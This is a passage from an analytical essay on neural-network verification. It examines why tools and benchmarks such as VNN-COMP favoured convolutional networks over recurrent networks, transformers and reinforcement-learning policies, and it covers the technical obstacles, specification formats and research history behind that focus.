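For a feed-forward network, the verifier pushes the zonotope through each layer once. For a loop of unlimited length, it also has to check whether the set after a step fits inside the set before it, which is required to establish an invariant. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) notes that none of the usual types of set combines fast propagation, fast containment checks and enough precision for both. These sets were designed for networks with a small, constant number of layers. The paper therefore introduces a new type of set that gives each coordinate its own error term.

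Measurements provide some of the evidence for this explanation. In the LSTM example, the relative error from gate products was about three times that from tanh, and POPQORN's certified distances shrank as the sequences got longer. A cleaner test would be to train a convolutional network and an LSTM on the same recordings and run the same verifier on both. The LSTM experiments instead compare verifiers with each other.

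The mathematics only partly explains the focus on convolutional networks, because researchers also favored them for methods where the mathematics isn't an obstacle. Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, but researchers test it mainly on images. Attacks need at most gradients, yet Huang and colleagues cited only a few attacks on recurrent networks.

Existing tools can also handle some recurrent networks. A plain recurrent network with 50 ReLUs, unrolled for ten steps, is a feed-forward network with 500 ReLUs, which is not much bigger than an ACAS Xu network. Nobody seems to have entered one in VNN-COMP. The difficulty of verifying recurrent networks therefore explains why those in the table are small better than it explains why there are so few papers.

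### Specifications that come with the data

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe that robustness can be stated as a formal specification. A short script can therefore turn a labelled test set into thousands of specifications, whereas the designers of ACAS Xu had to write its properties by hand.

On this explanation, verification should be common where labels and a distance are available, and rare elsewhere. Reinforcement-learning policies fit this pattern. Marzari and colleagues call step-wise tools the most mature for reinforcement learning, and step-wise properties are the ones that can reuse a classifier's specification. They attribute the lack of a standard multi-step benchmark to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and timing. Engineers had already written the requirements for ACAS Xu, and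 its policy became the field's oldest benchmark.

Ready-made specifications can explain why reinforcement-learning policies are verified less, and some of the gap for text, but they can't explain why so few people verify recurrent classifiers of sound or sensor readings. A recording of a spoken word has a label, and a limit in decibels can define how far the input may change, so researchers could produce specifications from Google Speech Commands about as easily as from CIFAR-10. Specifications for text are harder to write because words can't change by small amounts.

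All of this is inferred. The number of specifications is easy to count, but the counts don't reveal how researchers chose their topics.

### A question inherited from adversarial images

Another explanation is that verification researchers started from the problem raised by the adversarial images of 2013. Huang and colleagues cite the discovery of these images when they call robustness an important low-level requirement for certification. Their survey also defines a deep neural network as feed-forward, which excludes recurrent networks from its formal definitions. People who wrote verifiers also adopted the L∞ ball that attackers used, and even LSTM researchers tested on MNIST digits.

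Cordeiro and colleagues give the opposite order, in which verification started with networks that control autonomous systems and researchers later generalised it to robustness. The dates support this account, since the first attempts, in the early 2000s, were about aircraft. Adversarial images therefore can't be why people began to verify networks. Judging by the timing, they are probably a large part of why so many researchers joined in after 2014 and asked the same question.

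### What the formats and benchmarks reward

People who propose VNN-COMP benchmarks have left written evidence of the shared tools' influence, because they describe how they changed their problems to fit the tools. Ladner and colleagues reproduce these descriptions. One benchmark involves learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers handled this selection step badly or not at all, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

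James Ferlez stacked the parallel paths of his networks into a fully connected network with many zero weights, because many tools accept only fully connected networks. A team working on power grids moved the physical constraints into the network because the file format did not support sines or cosines.

Cordeiro and colleagues criticise the limits of the old format, VNN-LIB 1.0. Anyone with an unusual problem has to convert it before any tool will run on it, while a new image classifier needs almost no conversion.

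However, the competition adopted VNN-LIB only in its second edition, in 2021, and the 2018 surveys had already found the imbalance. The format may have prolonged the focus on convolutional networks but can't have started it. VNN-LIB also doesn't rule out recurrent networks, since users can unroll them.

If the old VNN-LIB format was a serious obstacle, version 2.0 should lead to benchmarks with loops within a few years. The four 2026 benchmarks that came only in the new version are too few to show whether this is happening. A shortage of tools is also becoming a less convincing explanation, now that two people can build a competitive verifier in two months with an AI programming agent.

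### Policies under other names

Some of the gap comes from how the work is classified. Manganaris and colleagues found that work on learned robot policies is scattered over several literatures. In VNN-COMP's 2026 regular track, four of the 24 benchmarks concern controllers (ACAS Xu, cersyve, LinearizeNN and LSNC-ReLU), and they supply 338 of the 3,373 instances, about a tenth. Sorting the benchmarks by architecture puts nearly all of these controller instances under feed-forward networks.

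Surveys also understate what the tools can do. Marzari and colleagues list PyRAT as a tool for fully connected and convolutional networks, and an earlier version of NNV as one for fully connected networks and neural differential equations. But the developers of both tools also list recurrent networks.

Reclassifying the research considerably narrows the verification gap for reinforcement-learning policies, at least for single decisions and for small systems with known physics. It does little to narrow the gap for recurrent networks. Counting more tools that accept LSTMs doesn't change this, because few experiments have used those tools to verify one, and those experiments have been small.

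### The shift to transformers

Recurrent networks may have been verified less because language researchers were already moving to transformers by the time anyone could verify an LSTM. The transformer was introduced in 2017, the same year as Reluplex. POPQORN, the first verifier with guaranteed bounds for LSTMs, followed in 2019, and Zhouxing Shi and colleagues had published a verifier for transformers by 2020.

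This explanation is also inferred from dates. It can't explain the imbalance that surveys found in 2018, when LSTMs were still standard for speech and text. Papers on recurrent networks were already few before the shift, and a few have continued to appear since: Cert-RNN in 2021, RNN-Guard and a method for NNV in 2023, DeepPrism in 2025, and Lin and Hong's splitting method in 2026.

Demand has not determined which networks get verified most. Transformers are now so widely used that *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "urgent need" for verification, but the proofs are still far behind the models.

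The reason is partly the one that made LSTMs hard. In a transformer's attention layer, each position i in the text compares its query vector q with the key vector k of every position j that it can see, and uses the results to mix their value vectors v:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

These lines omit the usual constant that scales the scores. If the input is uncertain, q, k, w and v are too, so the first and third lines multiply uncertain values, as LSTM gates do. The second line, called softmax, uses exponentials and a division. Marzari and colleagues point out that attention and softmax violate the piecewise-linear assumptions behind many verifiers.

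There are also many more products than the 1,344 in a small LSTM layer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 blocks and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 768 numbers. For a text of 100 tokens, it computes about 47 million products for the scores s alone.

The transformers that tools do verify are heavily simplified. For VNN-COMP's benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team cut its vision transformers down to two or three layers with three attention heads each. They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the uncertain values, with batch normalisation, which is linear because its constants are fixed after training. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of the cases unproved at a small ε of 1/255.

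Huang, Wei and colleagues improved on known linear bounds by interpolating between them and tuning the mixture, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. Their method verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and in a comparison of output ranges, its advantage grew with the depth of the network.

Some researchers have worked directly on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers representing the text change slightly. The method builds a zonotope from the network's local slopes. It computes these slopes for only a limited number of the 50,257 possible tokens, because computing them for all would take too much work.

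The method also relies on a safety multiplier that its developers chose by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, none of the 450 tests produced a wrong certificate, but the share of cases certified at a change of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. The tests used 150 different inputs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% per input. The results are useful evidence of stability, but they are not proofs of the kind a sound verifier gives.

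*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using the verifier CORA. Its method can return "unknown", a trade-off that lets it handle larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team. Its subtitle describes the work as a step "towards" enclosing the values inside large GPT models.

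Memory also limits the verification of every architecture. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values, linear upper and lower bounds for all the neurons need about three billion coefficients, or 12 GB. The graphics processor that most VNN-COMP teams used in 2026 has 24 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two techniques from the training of large models to split such matrices across several processors. This makes room for bigger networks but doesn't tighten loose bounds.

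The shift to transformers may well have kept recurrent networks from catching up after 2020, but it is a poor explanation for why they were already behind.

### Was the concentration a mistake?

The argument for concentrating on convolutional networks is that a young field needs a shared problem. Cordeiro and colleagues say VNN-COMP has been important in consolidating the research community and developing standards. Without common benchmarks, nobody could have measured how much faster verification of ACAS Xu has become since 2017.

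The methods could also be adapted to other kinds of models. Fast-Lin and DeepPoly were developed for feed-forward networks, and POPQORN and Prover adapted their approaches to recurrent ones. α,β-CROWN, whose developers tested its main techniques on image classifiers, is now used to prove the stability of simulated quadrotors. This is probably the best argument for concentrating on convolutional networks, because work on CIFAR-10 contributed to some of the progress elsewhere.

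Lin and colleagues say that the lack of attention to verifying recurrent networks holds them back in "vital applications". The proposal for the text benchmark safeNLP objects to a notable lack of work on verifying language systems. It describes this gap as critical because chatbots already give medical advice, and because European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when somebody asks.

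Marzari and colleagues describe a fundamental mismatch between classical verification and reinforcement learning. A policy can be robust at every step and still lead to a crash, because small errors build up over a long run. Better bounds on single decisions would not fix that. If they are right, what researchers have learned from verifying image models carries over only in part, and they still have to work out what makes a good specification for a long run.

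Researchers have also criticized the shared problems themselves. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark made of artificially hardened networks, say that many existing instances are too easy or too hard and that the benchmarks lack architectural diversity. Marzari and colleagues found that many tools perform about equally well on an ACAS Xu property but differ widely on other reinforcement-learning tasks, so a developer who tested only on ACAS Xu would have missed those differences.

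Feed-forward networks and robustness seem like a sensible place to start, but it is harder to justify focusing on them for so long. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has barely improved in years, so another paper on it would probably add little. A first public benchmark with a small LSTM would take modest effort and would show how the tools advertised as supporting recurrent networks compare.

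It is unclear how much harm the neglect has done, because nobody seems to have counted which architectures run in safety-critical products. Collins Aerospace chose convolutional networks for its aircraft-maintenance benchmark, even though the data are sequences. This may be a sign that industry has little need for verified recurrent networks, but the low demand may itself be a result of the neglect, because companies that need approval from a certification authority have a reason to avoid networks that are hard to verify.
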